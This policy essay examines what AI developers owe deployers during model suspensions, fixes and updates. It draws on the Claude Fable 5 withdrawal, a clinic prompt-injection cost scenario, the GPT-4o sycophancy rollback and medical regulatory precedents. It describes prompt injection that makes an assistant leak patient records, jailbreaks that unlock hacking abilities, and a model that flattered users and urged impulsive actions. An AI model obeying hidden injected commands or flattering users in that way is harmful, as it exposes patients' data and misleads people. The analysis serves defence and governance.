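Deployers got hardly any warning. Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Claude's status page, dates the notice to 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, after the suspension had happened. Anthropic had received the letter three and a half hours earlier. It may have hoped to change the government's mind, but a message at 6 p.m. that a shutdown was likely would have let some engineers switch models before the weekend. Customers of intermediaries learned even less. Vercel, whose gateway gives software teams access to many companies' models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return.

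Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running, so substitutes were available. According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to another model, while API requests to Fable 5 returned errors. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their systems for every model name, alias and routing rule that might still point to the withdrawn models. Even companies with only American staff needed to do this.

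Opus was not good enough for some customers. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Companies now build on a new model the week it appears, so a developer can no longer assume that an early withdrawal is harmless, though Legion's description sounds exaggerated for a model that had existed for three days. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica within three days, before customers came to depend on them. Legion did not sue Anthropic, and according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* it told the court that Anthropic had merely complied with a government command.

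Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing *Forbes*, describes partial refunds for subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14 and cancelled by June 20, ten days before anyone knew when the model would return. The outage also took up ten of the 14 days for which Anthropic had included Fable 5 in paid plans at no extra cost. After the return, Anthropic included it again for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit, and after complaints extended the offer from July 7 to July 12 and then to July 19. Businesses that pay by use stopped paying for the model when it became unavailable, but the reported refunds did not cover the engineering time they had lost. Service agreements typically do not cover a shutdown ordered by a government.

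Customers who bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer to regain access than Anthropic's direct customers. On June 30 Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. These customers can also wait longer for improvements. Anthropic's August 6 update to its biology classifier reached its own products first, with the cloud platforms to follow.

Once the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and it set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports from researchers. It made deployers no comparable promises about warning, substitutes or compensation.

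### When a restriction is fair to deployers

A restriction may be necessary and still treat deployers badly. It seems fair to ask that it be proportionate to the danger, that no gentler measure would do, that whoever imposes it explain why, that there be a known way to end it, and that deployers get help to carry on in the meantime. The government and Anthropic each made decisions in June, so these conditions apply to both.

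Whether the order was proportionate depends on how much Amazon's technique added to what attackers could already do. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, the withdrawal prevented almost nothing. But the government did not know that on June 12, and it feared that the technique would unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities, in which case even a small chance of misuse would have mattered a great deal. That might justify stopping the model over a weekend, but 18 days is much harder to justify because trying the same prompts on other models should take hours.

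The order was clearly not the least restrictive measure available. The concern was hacking, but foreigners lost access to Fable 5 for every purpose, including spreadsheets. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the safeguards for them. It did not apply to American criminals. Lutnick's June 26 exemption suggests that Commerce could have exempted trusted organisations and their foreign staff from the start.

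Anthropic had less choice. It could perhaps have kept the model running for businesses that vouched for their users, if it had prepared a list of such businesses in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. But most hospitals and banks employ foreigners, and each would have needed a licence. Anthropic had only a few hours and was under threat of prosecution, so shutting the model down for everyone was probably the only safe way to comply.

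Anthropic explained the shutdown fairly well. That night it told customers what had happened, what it thought the concern was, and which models still worked. But Anthropic was an interested party, and the government gave customers no account to compare with Anthropic's. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out at the time that officials had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. The government could have said what kind of harm it feared without revealing the attack technique.

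For most of the 18 days, the conditions for restoring access were unclear. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts think no model can meet that standard, so it amounted to a permanent ban. In the end, restoring access seems to have required a classifier that stopped the reported technique almost every time, after testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to meet an extremely high standard, with outside testers, before bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe. Even a standard that high can be public, and publishing it would have let deployers estimate how long to plan for.

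Helping customers keep their services running was the condition that Anthropic could most easily have prepared for. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallback arrangements with customers in advance, write them into contracts, and keep a list of safety-critical customers to contact first. In June, a clinic and a hobbyist apparently got the same notice. Deployers share this responsibility. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model, and a company that had already tested its product on Opus 4.8 would have lost an evening instead of three weeks. O'Brien and colleagues also want uptime guarantees to include an exception for emergencies, because a developer that owes penalties for every hour offline may bring back a dangerous model too soon. A credit or refund fixed in advance would put much less pressure on the developer.

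### The break-even point for the clinics

The clinic company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Until the fix arrives, it can leave the assistant running, disconnect the records, or switch the assistant off. Suppose that *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *L* is the loss if one happens, and *H* is the daily harm of having the assistant off. If the only options are to leave it running or switch it off, the company should switch it off when *p* × *L* is greater than *H*, so the break-even chance is *H* divided by *L*.

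The following figures are invented, apart from the size of the business. The assistant saves a minute on each of 60,000 messages a day. Without it, staff need 1,000 more hours a day, which cost $36,000 at $36 an hour. Adding $9,000 for the harm to patients from slower replies makes *H* $45,000. With the developer's filter on, which the attack gets past 1 time in 20, an attacker who sent one message to each clinic would cause about 15 leaks. If each leak exposes 300 patients and harms each of them by $1,000, *L* is $4.5 million.

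The break-even chance is therefore 1% a day, and the clinics should switch the assistant off only if the chance is higher than that.

Disconnecting the records changes the calculation. Staff then spend about 15 seconds a message looking things up, or 250 hours a day, which costs $9,000. Some risk remains, because hidden text might still make the assistant reveal the message it is handling, so suppose that an attack would do 5% of the original damage. The expected daily cost of each option then depends on the chance of an attack:

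| Daily chance of an attack | Leave it running | Disconnect the records | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,500 | $9,225 | $45,000 |
| 0.5% | $22,500 | $10,125 | $45,000 |
| 2% | $90,000 | $13,500 | $45,000 |
| 20% | $900,000 | $54,000 | $45,000 |

Disconnecting the records becomes worthwhile at a daily risk of about 0.2%, and a complete shutdown is better only above 16%. A good interim measure therefore gives the company reason to act at a fifth of the risk that would otherwise warrant it, and makes a full shutdown much harder to justify.

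Nobody knows the chance of an attack, however, and relying on the most likely figure can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the company thinks it 90% likely that only the finder knows the trick, which would make the daily chance of an attack 0.1%, and 10% likely that criminals are already sharing it, which would make the daily chance 20%. If the company used the most likely figure, 0.1%, it would do nothing. But it should use the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each is, which is about 2.1%. At that level of risk, the company should disconnect the records today, or switch the assistant off if it could only be on or off.

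The developer can then reduce the uncertainty by searching its logs. Suppose a search would find traces 80% of the time if criminals were using the trick. If it finds nothing, the chance that they are using it falls from 10% to about 2%, and the average chance of an attack falls to roughly 0.5% a day. A company that can only turn the whole assistant on or off could now turn it back on, but one that can disconnect the records separately should leave them disconnected until the fix arrives.

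The estimate of the loss is just as uncertain. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 messages to each clinic instead of one should succeed at about 192 of them. The loss would then be nearly $58 million, and the break-even chance for switching off would drop from 1% to less than 0.1%. The $1,000 for each patient is the easiest figure to get wrong, because the clinics pay for the extra staff hours while patients suffer most of the damage from a leak. A company that quietly halved that figure would accept twice the risk to patients' records before switching off.

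The developer has to make this calculation for all its customers at once. Suppose it has 1,000 business customers like the clinic company, but only 20 have connected the model to private records, and each of those 20 has a 2% chance of being attacked on any given day. Each day, withdrawing the model would cost the customers a total of $45 million and prevent an expected loss of $1.8 million. Blocking file access for just the 20 would cost them $180,000 a day and prevent nearly all of that loss. The developer can identify those 20 from its own traffic.

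## Fixing the flaw and helping deployers adopt the fix

While the clinics' assistant works without access to the records, staff spend about 250 extra hours a day looking things up by hand. How long this lasts depends on when the developer produces a fix and how much work the company must do before it can safely reconnect the records.

Mitigation, remediation and support are distinct. Mitigation, such as disconnecting the model from records, reduces the risk but leaves the flaw in place. Remediation removes the flaw or brings its risk down to an acceptable level. Support, such as test cases or extra time, helps deployers adopt the remedy. A developer can do one well and neglect the others. For example, it might retrain the model within a week but leave 1,000 customers to find out for themselves which of their products no longer work.

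Mitigation and remediation are hard to separate for AI models, because a repair usually makes an attack rarer but seldom stops it altogether. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a workable rule for such cases in *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). A measure that customers apply themselves can count as remediation if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If the manufacturer's notice offers no way to do that, the remediation is incomplete. The developer's input filter in the clinic case is only a mitigation under this rule, because the attack still gets past it 1 time in 20.

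### Ways to fix a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can choose among several kinds of fix, and some disturb a deployer's tested product much more than others.

| Fix | What the developer changes | What a deployer may notice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The standing text that the model reads before each conversation | Small shifts in tone or content | A clever prompt may override them |
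| New safety classifier | The system that checks requests and answers | Slower answers, and blocks on some harmless requests | Attackers can split a request into innocent-looking parts |
| Retraining | The model's parameters | Any answer may change | New attacks may still work |
| Rollback | The version in use, back to an earlier one | Familiar behaviour, without the latest improvements | No help if the earlier version has the flaw too |
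| Replacement | The version in use, forward or to a different model | Enough changes to require a full retest | Deployers need time to adapt |

A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing text given to the model, within hours, but usually only in its own apps. Deployers that build on the API mostly write their own system prompts, so the developer can do little more than suggest wording.

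Adding a new classifier doesn't change the main model, so a deployer's tested answers stay the same except where the classifier blocks something. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes several ways to build one. The simplest is an ordinary language model instructed to look for harmful content, which takes little time to set up but adds cost and delay to every message. A classifier the developer trains for the purpose usually runs faster and can stop an answer halfway, but it takes longer to build. A probe is a small program that reads the model's internal activity as it works. It costs little and adds almost no delay, but the developer generally has to retrain it for each new version of the model, so a flaw the probe had closed could reopen after an update.

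All of these can block harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did during routine coding. If a classifier wrongly blocked 1 in 200 of the clinics' 60,000 daily messages, about 300 patients a day, or one in each clinic, would get no reply from the assistant. That is tolerable if the software passes blocked messages to a member of staff, but dangerous if the messages disappear.

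Retraining affects more of the deployer's product. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeatedly patching a model against new attacks can cause "over-refusal", where the model turns down legitimate requests such as medical questions. The clinics might have a similar problem. Training a model to ignore commands hidden in messages could also teach it to ignore a patient who writes "please send my results to my new doctor", since that is a command in a message too.

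Safety training is also easy to undo. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place, and training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to reverse it. A deployer that trains the repaired model further on its own data should therefore rerun the attack tests afterwards.

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model by filtering its training data or making it "unlearn" particular subjects. The Forum regards unlearning as exploratory, partly because a little further training can bring the knowledge back. Removing knowledge would not help the clinics, because their flaw comes from the model's ability to read messages and open files, which is what the company bought it for.

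### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This was a flaw rather than a vulnerability, since nobody had attacked the model, but OpenAI recognised that it raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

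According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It took that long even though a rollback is about the easiest kind of repair, since the old model already exists and people have used it for months.

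The rollback was a mitigation, too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, said the company was still testing new fixes. The rollback also presumably removed useful changes along with the harmful ones. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that each had looked good separately but that together they had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

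A fix for a vulnerability is itself an update, so a developer that hurries one out could easily repeat OpenAI's mistake. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a business whose product began behaving oddly that weekend would have had no reason to suspect the model. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations.

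Rolling back to an earlier version works best when a recent update introduced the flaw. It would not help the clinics, because all current versions of their model have it.

### The FDA's guidance for medical devices

Medical device makers have long dealt with products that people depend on and that a hurried repair could damage. In its guidance, the FDA asks them to judge how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability and how badly that would harm patients, on a scale from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). Even in hard cases, the manufacturer must then classify the risk as either controlled or uncontrolled. A risk is controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if inadequate safeguards leave that chance too high.

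Often nobody can estimate how likely an attack is. Device makers traditionally use a reasonable worst case or assume that the attack will happen. The FDA accepts both approaches but prefers a scoring system such as CVSS.

When the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can treat the repair as a routine update and generally does not have to report it. When it is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should fix it as quickly as possible, and a regulation called part 806 requires it to report the vulnerability to the FDA. People often describe the guidance as setting deadlines of 30 and 60 days, but these are conditions under which the FDA does not intend to enforce that reporting rule:

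1. There are no known deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer tells its customers, identifies interim measures and draws up a plan for the fix.
3. Within 60 days, the manufacturer fixes the vulnerability, checks that the change works and distributes it.
4. The manufacturer is an active member of an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices, and gives it any notices sent to customers.

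Both periods are upper limits, since the manufacturer is supposed to act "as soon as possible". The message to customers must at least describe the vulnerability and its likely impact, explain any interim measures, and promise to tell them when a fix is available. It does not have to give a date for the fix, though the clinic company would badly want one.

One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the clinic case. A manufacturer learns of a vulnerability for which it has no update yet. Within 30 days, it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, and once they do, the risk counts as controlled. But the manufacturer decides that disconnection is not workable long term and distributes a patch within the 60 days. Likewise, a developer that tells the clinics to disconnect their records has dealt with the danger for now, but it should not treat disconnection as a permanent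 solution.

However, the clinic leak would not trigger the FDA's timetable. The guidance defines "patient harm" as physical injury or damage to health, which excludes the loss of confidential information. In another of its examples, a misconfigured database lets strangers read patients' information but not alter it, and the manufacturer classes the risk as controlled. The manufacturer still notifies customers, and privacy law may impose separate duties. This definition suits an agency whose job is to make sure devices work safely, but an AI developer that borrowed the timetable would need a broader one, since much of what its customers stand to lose is private data.

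The guidance is ten years old and has never been binding, but it still appears to be current. The FDA has added a note that its rules on manufacturers' quality systems changed on February 2, 2026, and that companies should check their practices against the new rules. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes newer FDA guidance on security before sale as supplementing the postmarket guidance, not replacing it. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that manufacturers now also have to give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale.

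### Correction, removal and the 2017 pacemaker update

US medical device regulation distinguishes a correction, in which the manufacturer repairs, adjusts or relabels a device where it is, from a removal, in which the manufacturer takes the device away. "Recall" covers both, so a recalled device often stays in use. In these terms, retraining a hosted model is a correction, while the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was a removal.

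In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report alleging security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. According to The Washington Times (2017), St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation. Abbott bought the company the following January. About a year after the allegations, on August 29, 2017, FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) announced a correction for the 465,000 affected pacemakers implanted in the United States. Someone with commercially available equipment could have sent commands to a pacemaker, draining its battery or making it pace the heart wrongly. There were no known reports of harm to patients. The update required any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker to prove that it had permission. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure,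 and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* records that an outside security firm checked that the update worked.

Patients could not install the update at home. They had to visit a clinic, where it took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. There was also a small risk that the update would go wrong, which the FDA described using the manufacturer's record from an earlier update. If all 465,000 patients had it and the old rates held, the results would be roughly these:

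| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working | 0.003% | 14 |

A patient had about a 3 in 100,000 chance of losing the pacemaker's function to the update, and an unknown chance of someday being attacked. If the two events were equally bad, the update would have been worth installing only if it prevented more than about 14 attacks among all the patients. In fact, fewer would have been enough, because a pacemaker that failed during the update would fail in front of medical staff, while an attack could happen anywhere.

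The FDA and Abbott left the decision to patients and their doctors, who were to discuss it at the next regular visit and consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, the device's age and what the patient wanted. Patients who could not do without pacing might have the update at a hospital equipped to take over if pacing failed. Staff were to save the settings beforehand and check the device afterwards. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing or replacing pacemakers as a precaution because surgery has its own risks.

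### When a fix breaks the deployer's product

Under the FDA's general guidance, a control should not introduce more risk than the original vulnerability, a rule the pacemaker case illustrates. Model developers can't apply this rule on their own, because the risk a fix introduces depends mostly on the deployer's product.

Suppose 600 of the clinics' 60,000 daily messages are urgent. The old model misses 1% of them, or 6 a day, and the retrained model misses 3%, or 18 a day. (These figures are invented.) The retrained model misses more because it has learned to ignore text that reads like a command, and patients with urgent problems tend to write things like "call me now". With the records already disconnected, an attack could do only limited damage, so switching to the fixed model at once would probably hurt patients more than waiting two weeks while the company adjusts its instructions.

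The developer should therefore tell deployers what is likely to go wrong with the fix, as the FDA did with the malfunction rates, and give them some say over the timing. But deployers have a weaker claim to choose than pacemaker patients did, because a patient who declined the update mostly accepted a risk to their own body, while the clinic company would be accepting a risk on behalf of patients who don't know there was a choice.

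Whether the developer keeps the old version available should also depend on the kind of flaw. A prompt injection flaw mainly endangers the people served by deployers who keep the old version. With a serious jailbreak, the people who most want the old version intend to abuse it, so the developer can't sensibly keep offering it. It could make an exception for deployers whose users it has vetted.

A developer can also attach conditions to the delay. It could keep the old model running for a few weeks but switch off file access on its own servers. The company would then get its two weeks, and the records would be safe even if somebody there forgot to disconnect them.

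### What support could include

Test cases are probably the easiest kind of support to provide. The developer already has attacks from building the fix, and it could give deployers harmless versions of them, along with ordinary requests that the fix is likely to block by mistake. It should also say how many times to run each test. If an attack fails 30 times in a row against the new model, that shows something has changed, but the attack might still work nearly 1 time in 10. To be equally confident that it works less than 1 time in 100, a deployer needs about 300 failures in a row, and a program could run that many tests in an afternoon.

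The old and new versions should also run side by side for a while. The FDA is considering a similar test for medical devices that contain generative AI, which it included in an August 2026 discussion paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) calls this test shadow deployment, in which the system handles real cases and staff record its answers but do not use them in care. The clinic company could send each message to both models for two weeks, act only on the old model's answers, and have a nurse review the messages on which the models disagree. That would catch the overlooked urgent messages before they led to a patient being harmed.

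Help with migration could be as simple as a list of known differences between the versions, with advice on rewording instructions. Customers whose failures could injure people might need phone support from an engineer. At a cent a message, running both models for two weeks would cost the clinic company an extra $8,400. It seems fair for the developer to waive that charge, since its flaw made the overlap necessary.

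Full compensation for the deployer's testing and engineering time is harder to defend. If a developer had to cover these costs for every customer whenever it repaired something, it would have a reason to repair less, or to choose small patches over proper fixes. As with outages, a sum set in advance would mostly avoid this problem.

### Pinned versions and retirement

Many deployers avoid unexpected changes by pinning, which means staying on one dated version of a model when newer ones appear. In 2025, OpenAI's documentation advised businesses to do this for products in regular use, and Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. These policies work well for ordinary retirements, but a pinned version keeps its flaws as well as its familiar behaviour. If the flaw leaks patient records, for example, 60 days is a long time to keep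 running that version.

This problem is more serious for medical device makers who build on other companies' models, because regulators expect them to know what is in their product. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the FDA asks in its paper how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to third-party models. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a model's developer may make such a change without the manufacturer requesting it. In 2024, the owner of Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, suggested that manufacturers rerun their performance tests every night to catch a cloud company changing a model without notice. The consultancy now advises manufacturers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes with the model vendor immediately.

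One idea in the discussion paper could be useful outside medicine. The FDA already lets some device makers agree in advance on which changes they may later make without a new submission, under a "predetermined change control plan." A developer and a deployer could write a similar plan into their contract. For instance, new classifiers might take effect immediately, while the old model would stay available for two weeks after a retrained one is released, unless attackers are already using the flaw. Both sides would then know what to expect in an emergency, when there is no time to negotiate.

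The FDA has not committed to any of this. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and is not even draft guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the FDA document, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft generative AI guidance in fiscal year 2027.

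### How quickly a fix should come

Google does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

There is considerable evidence that developers can build good defences without waiting for long-term research. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Google DeepMind belongs, reports that Anthropic trained earlier classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules, and that these classifiers held off universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many kinds of harmful request) through thousands of hours of human testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite research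 by one of them that combined simple, public techniques against four leading models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models. This suggests that some developers already had much better defences than others.

Google has a point about complete fixes, though. The Frontier Model Forum describes training against known attacks as a cat-and-mouse game that may miss new ones, and nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. But part of the disagreement seems to be over what counts as a fix. Blocking a reported class of attacks may take days or weeks, while making a model resist attacks nobody has thought of yet may well take years. Deployers mostly need that first kind of fix. Even if Google were entirely right, a slow fix would be a poor reason not to take reports, because the longer it takes, the more deployers need interim measures.

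Developers now set their own timetables, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI gets no guarantee that developers will act on a finding. The two want their proposed clearinghouse to publish how long each model's fixes take, and think it could one day provide a basis for compulsory timelines.

The FDA's two-stage timetable is a reasonable model because it asks for interim measures early and allows more time for the fix. But its periods are too long for hosted models, since a developer can add a filter for every customer in one evening, whereas a pacemaker needs a visit to a clinic. About a day for the first interim measure and a few weeks for the fix seems achievable for most flaws, with a published explanation when the developer needs longer. A fixed time limit on retraining would be risky because it would encourage developers to skip the testing that might have caught GPT-4o's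 sycophancy.

### The deployer's part

The FDA says manufacturers, health care facilities, providers and patients share responsibility for the security of medical devices. Deployers are responsible for applying the fix, and many are slow to do it, as the number of unpatched PHP servers showed.

The developer of a hosted model can do much of the work itself, but pinned customers, like the owners of those servers, have to make the change themselves. Someone at the clinic company has to change the version name in its software, run the tests and check that blocked messages reach a person. The developer can see from its own traffic which customers have moved, so it can follow up with those that haven't and set a date for shutting off the flawed version. The FDA likewise expects manufacturers to follow up with users as needed after the first 60 days.

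Once the fix is in place, the company also has to decide whether to restore what it switched off. Reconnecting the records exactly as before would be a mistake, because someone will probably find another attack of this kind. The company could instead let the assistant open only the record of the patient whose message it is answering, so that the next successful attack would expose one patient rather than 300.

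## Updating deployers as knowledge changes

The developer's notice to disconnect the records will probably be out of date by the time the clinic company reconnects them. Its figures for how often the attack works, account of past attacks and date for the fix could all turn out to be wrong.

The duty to update requires a developer to correct or add to a notice when it learns something that would change what deployers should do, or that contradicts what it told them before. The developer owes the first notice because the model has a flaw, but it owes an update partly because deployers have acted on that notice and will assume it still holds if they hear nothing more.

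In the clinic case, five kinds of news would call for an update:

- **A changed severity rating.** Further tests show that the attack works 8 times in 10, not 3.
- **A new variant.** Someone gets the same result by hiding the text in a photograph.
- **A partial fix.** The retrained model resists the attack in English but not in Spanish.
- **A side effect.** The new model overlooks patients who write "call me now".
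- **Evidence of exploitation.** The developer, which had searched its logs only back to November 1, finds the attack in October.

Suppose the company had put the chance of an attack at 0.1% a day and left the records connected, which was the cheaper choice on the earlier figures. The developer then finds that its filter misses 1 attack in 4, not 1 in 20. An attacker who wrote to every clinic would cause about 75 leaks instead of 15, so the expected loss rises from $4,500 to $22,500 a day. Disconnecting the records would cost about $10,125, so the company should now disconnect them, but it won't know to do so unless the developer tells it about the new miss rate.

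Prompt updates also matter when the news is good. If the developer discovers that the attack never worked on the version the clinics use, the clinics lose $9,000 in staff time for each day it delays telling them.

### New findings in clinical trials

Medical research has had rules about updating people for decades. The Common Rule is the US policy on research with human participants that federal agencies conduct or fund. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations requires consent forms to state, "when appropriate", that researchers will pass on significant new findings that may affect a participant's willingness to continue. This is a little weaker than a requirement to tell participants about such findings, which is how people often summarise it. The rule sets no deadline for passing on findings, but the institution must keep a record of what participants received, generally for at least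 three years.

The test of willingness to continue would be too narrow for deployers, because the clinic company may be willing to keep using the model and still need to know that the filter has stopped working.

The rules for drug trials are more demanding. A sponsor, usually a drug company, runs the trial, and investigators, usually doctors, give the drug to participants. *IND safety reporting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the sponsor to notify the FDA and all participating investigators of a potential serious risk within 15 calendar days of deciding that the information qualifies for reporting. (An IND is an application to test an unapproved drug on people.) These investigators include those using the same drug in other trials. If a reaction is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must also tell the FDA within 7 calendar days of first hearing about it.

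The four kinds of finding that qualify are a serious and unexpected suspected reaction, a significant risk found in other studies, a significant risk found in animal or laboratory tests, and a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction. A reaction is unexpected if the investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, does not list it or lists only something milder or vaguer. This definition would work well for AI models. If the developer reported a 30% attack success rate in its notice and attackers now succeed 80% of the time, the increase is unexpected even though deployers already knew about the flaw.

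The rule also limits the number of reports by requiring the sponsor to have some evidence that the drug caused the event. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some liver injuries are. If the event is common in these patients even without the drug, the sponsor has to compare how often it happens with and without it. A model developer could treat evidence of exploitation in the same way. A single message containing the exact hidden text would justify an update, but a few complaints about odd replies would justify one only if they had become more frequent than usual.

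Each report must also list earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new one in light of them, so investigators can understand it without having to remember earlier letters. Relevant new information goes into a follow-up report marked as such, which the FDA wants within 15 calendar days of the sponsor receiving the information.

Filing a report does not mean a sponsor admits that its drug caused the harm, and the regulation expressly allows the sponsor to deny this. AI developers could put a similar clause in their contracts. This would partly address the worry that a written record of a known risk might help someone sue them.

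Some risks call for stopping a use as well as sending an update. *Review of ongoing investigations*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk to stop the trials that present it within 5 working days of deciding that they should stop. The sponsor must also notify the FDA, the review boards that approved the research, and every investigator who has ever taken part, and account for the remaining stock of the drug. Trials of the same drug that don't present the risk can continue. Similarly, a developer could block file access for some customers but not others.

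### When a genetic result changes

Genetic testing raises a slightly different problem, because a result can change long after the patient has gone home. Laboratories classify gene variants on a scale from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing), with "uncertain significance" in the middle, and reclassify them as evidence accumulates.

The National Academies' *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* (2018) favoured more disclosure in a long dispute over whether researchers should give participants their individual results at all. The committee wanted to replace firm rules about what researchers must or cannot disclose with a review of each study, weighing the value to participants, the risks and feasibility of returning results, and the quality of the laboratory. It also warned that people put too much or too little trust in a result when nobody explains the uncertainty. Many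 patients cannot tell whether a figure is inside the normal range. A deployer reading that an attack "now succeeds 12% of the time" has the same difficulty, so an update should give the old figure next to the new one.

*The Responsibility to Recontact Research Participants After Reinterpretation* (Bombard, Brothers and colleagues, 2019) sets out the American Society of Human Genetics' position on what researchers should do when the interpretation of a result they have already returned changes. The society strongly recommends trying to recontact participants if the new interpretation concerns the condition under study or could reasonably be expected to affect their medical care. Its advice to recontact is weaker when a variant has moved into or out of the pathogenic categories without affecting care. For lesser changes, a newsletter is probably enough.

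The case for recontact is strongest when the researchers told a participant something that now appears to be false. Bombard and colleagues derive this from truthfulness: having told someone that her variant is dangerous, a researcher who learns otherwise has some obligation to correct it. Murray and colleagues, whose study they cite, found four women who had had preventive surgery on their breasts or ovaries before laboratories reclassified their uncertain variants as benign. (In two cases the main documented reason was family history, so an earlier correction might not have changed the decision.)

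The society limits the duty in several ways:

| Limit | The society's position |
|---|---|
| Time | Strongly recommended recontact should happen within six months of the reinterpretation |
| Cost | The responsibility lasts only as long as the research funding, and requires only a good-faith effort |
| Searching | Researchers need not hunt through data or literature for changes |
| Consent | Participants should hear about the plan beforehand and may decline new results |

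Bombard and colleagues warn that researchers could abuse the limit on cost by calling something impracticable when it is merely inconvenient, so they want a review board or advisory group to decide what is impracticable. AI developers have no equivalent body, and a developer that decides alone whether an update is worth the trouble has the same temptation.

For patients in ordinary care, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics treats recontact as a shared responsibility (David, Best and colleagues, 2019, *Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results*). The laboratory tells the physician who ordered the test, the physician makes reasonable efforts to reach the patient, and the patient keeps their contact details current. Before testing, physicians should explain that results can change and that they cannot promise to get in touch unless the patient asks. The college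 found no clear legal duty to recontact patients, but it did find an ethical duty to at least try when the new information could meaningfully change their care.

### Partial entrustment

These limits need a justification, because a doctor who learned that a patient's treatment was harmful could hardly use a spent budget as an excuse. In 2004 the philosopher Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky proposed an account of what researchers owe participants beyond keeping the study itself safe. They wanted a position between seeing the researcher as a pure scientist, who owes nothing more, and seeing the researcher as a personal physician, who owes complete care.

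On their account, people who join a study permit researchers to do otherwise forbidden things, such as drawing their blood or reading their records, and so entrust them with part of their health. These permissions set the scope of the researchers' duty. If a blood test in a malaria study shows signs of leukaemia, the researchers have to respond, because they learned of it by using a permission the participant gave them. A bad knee would be outside the scope. How much they must do depends on how vulnerable the participant is, how deep and long the relationship has been, how much the participant depends on them, and how much gratitude the researchers owe for the burdens the participant took on.

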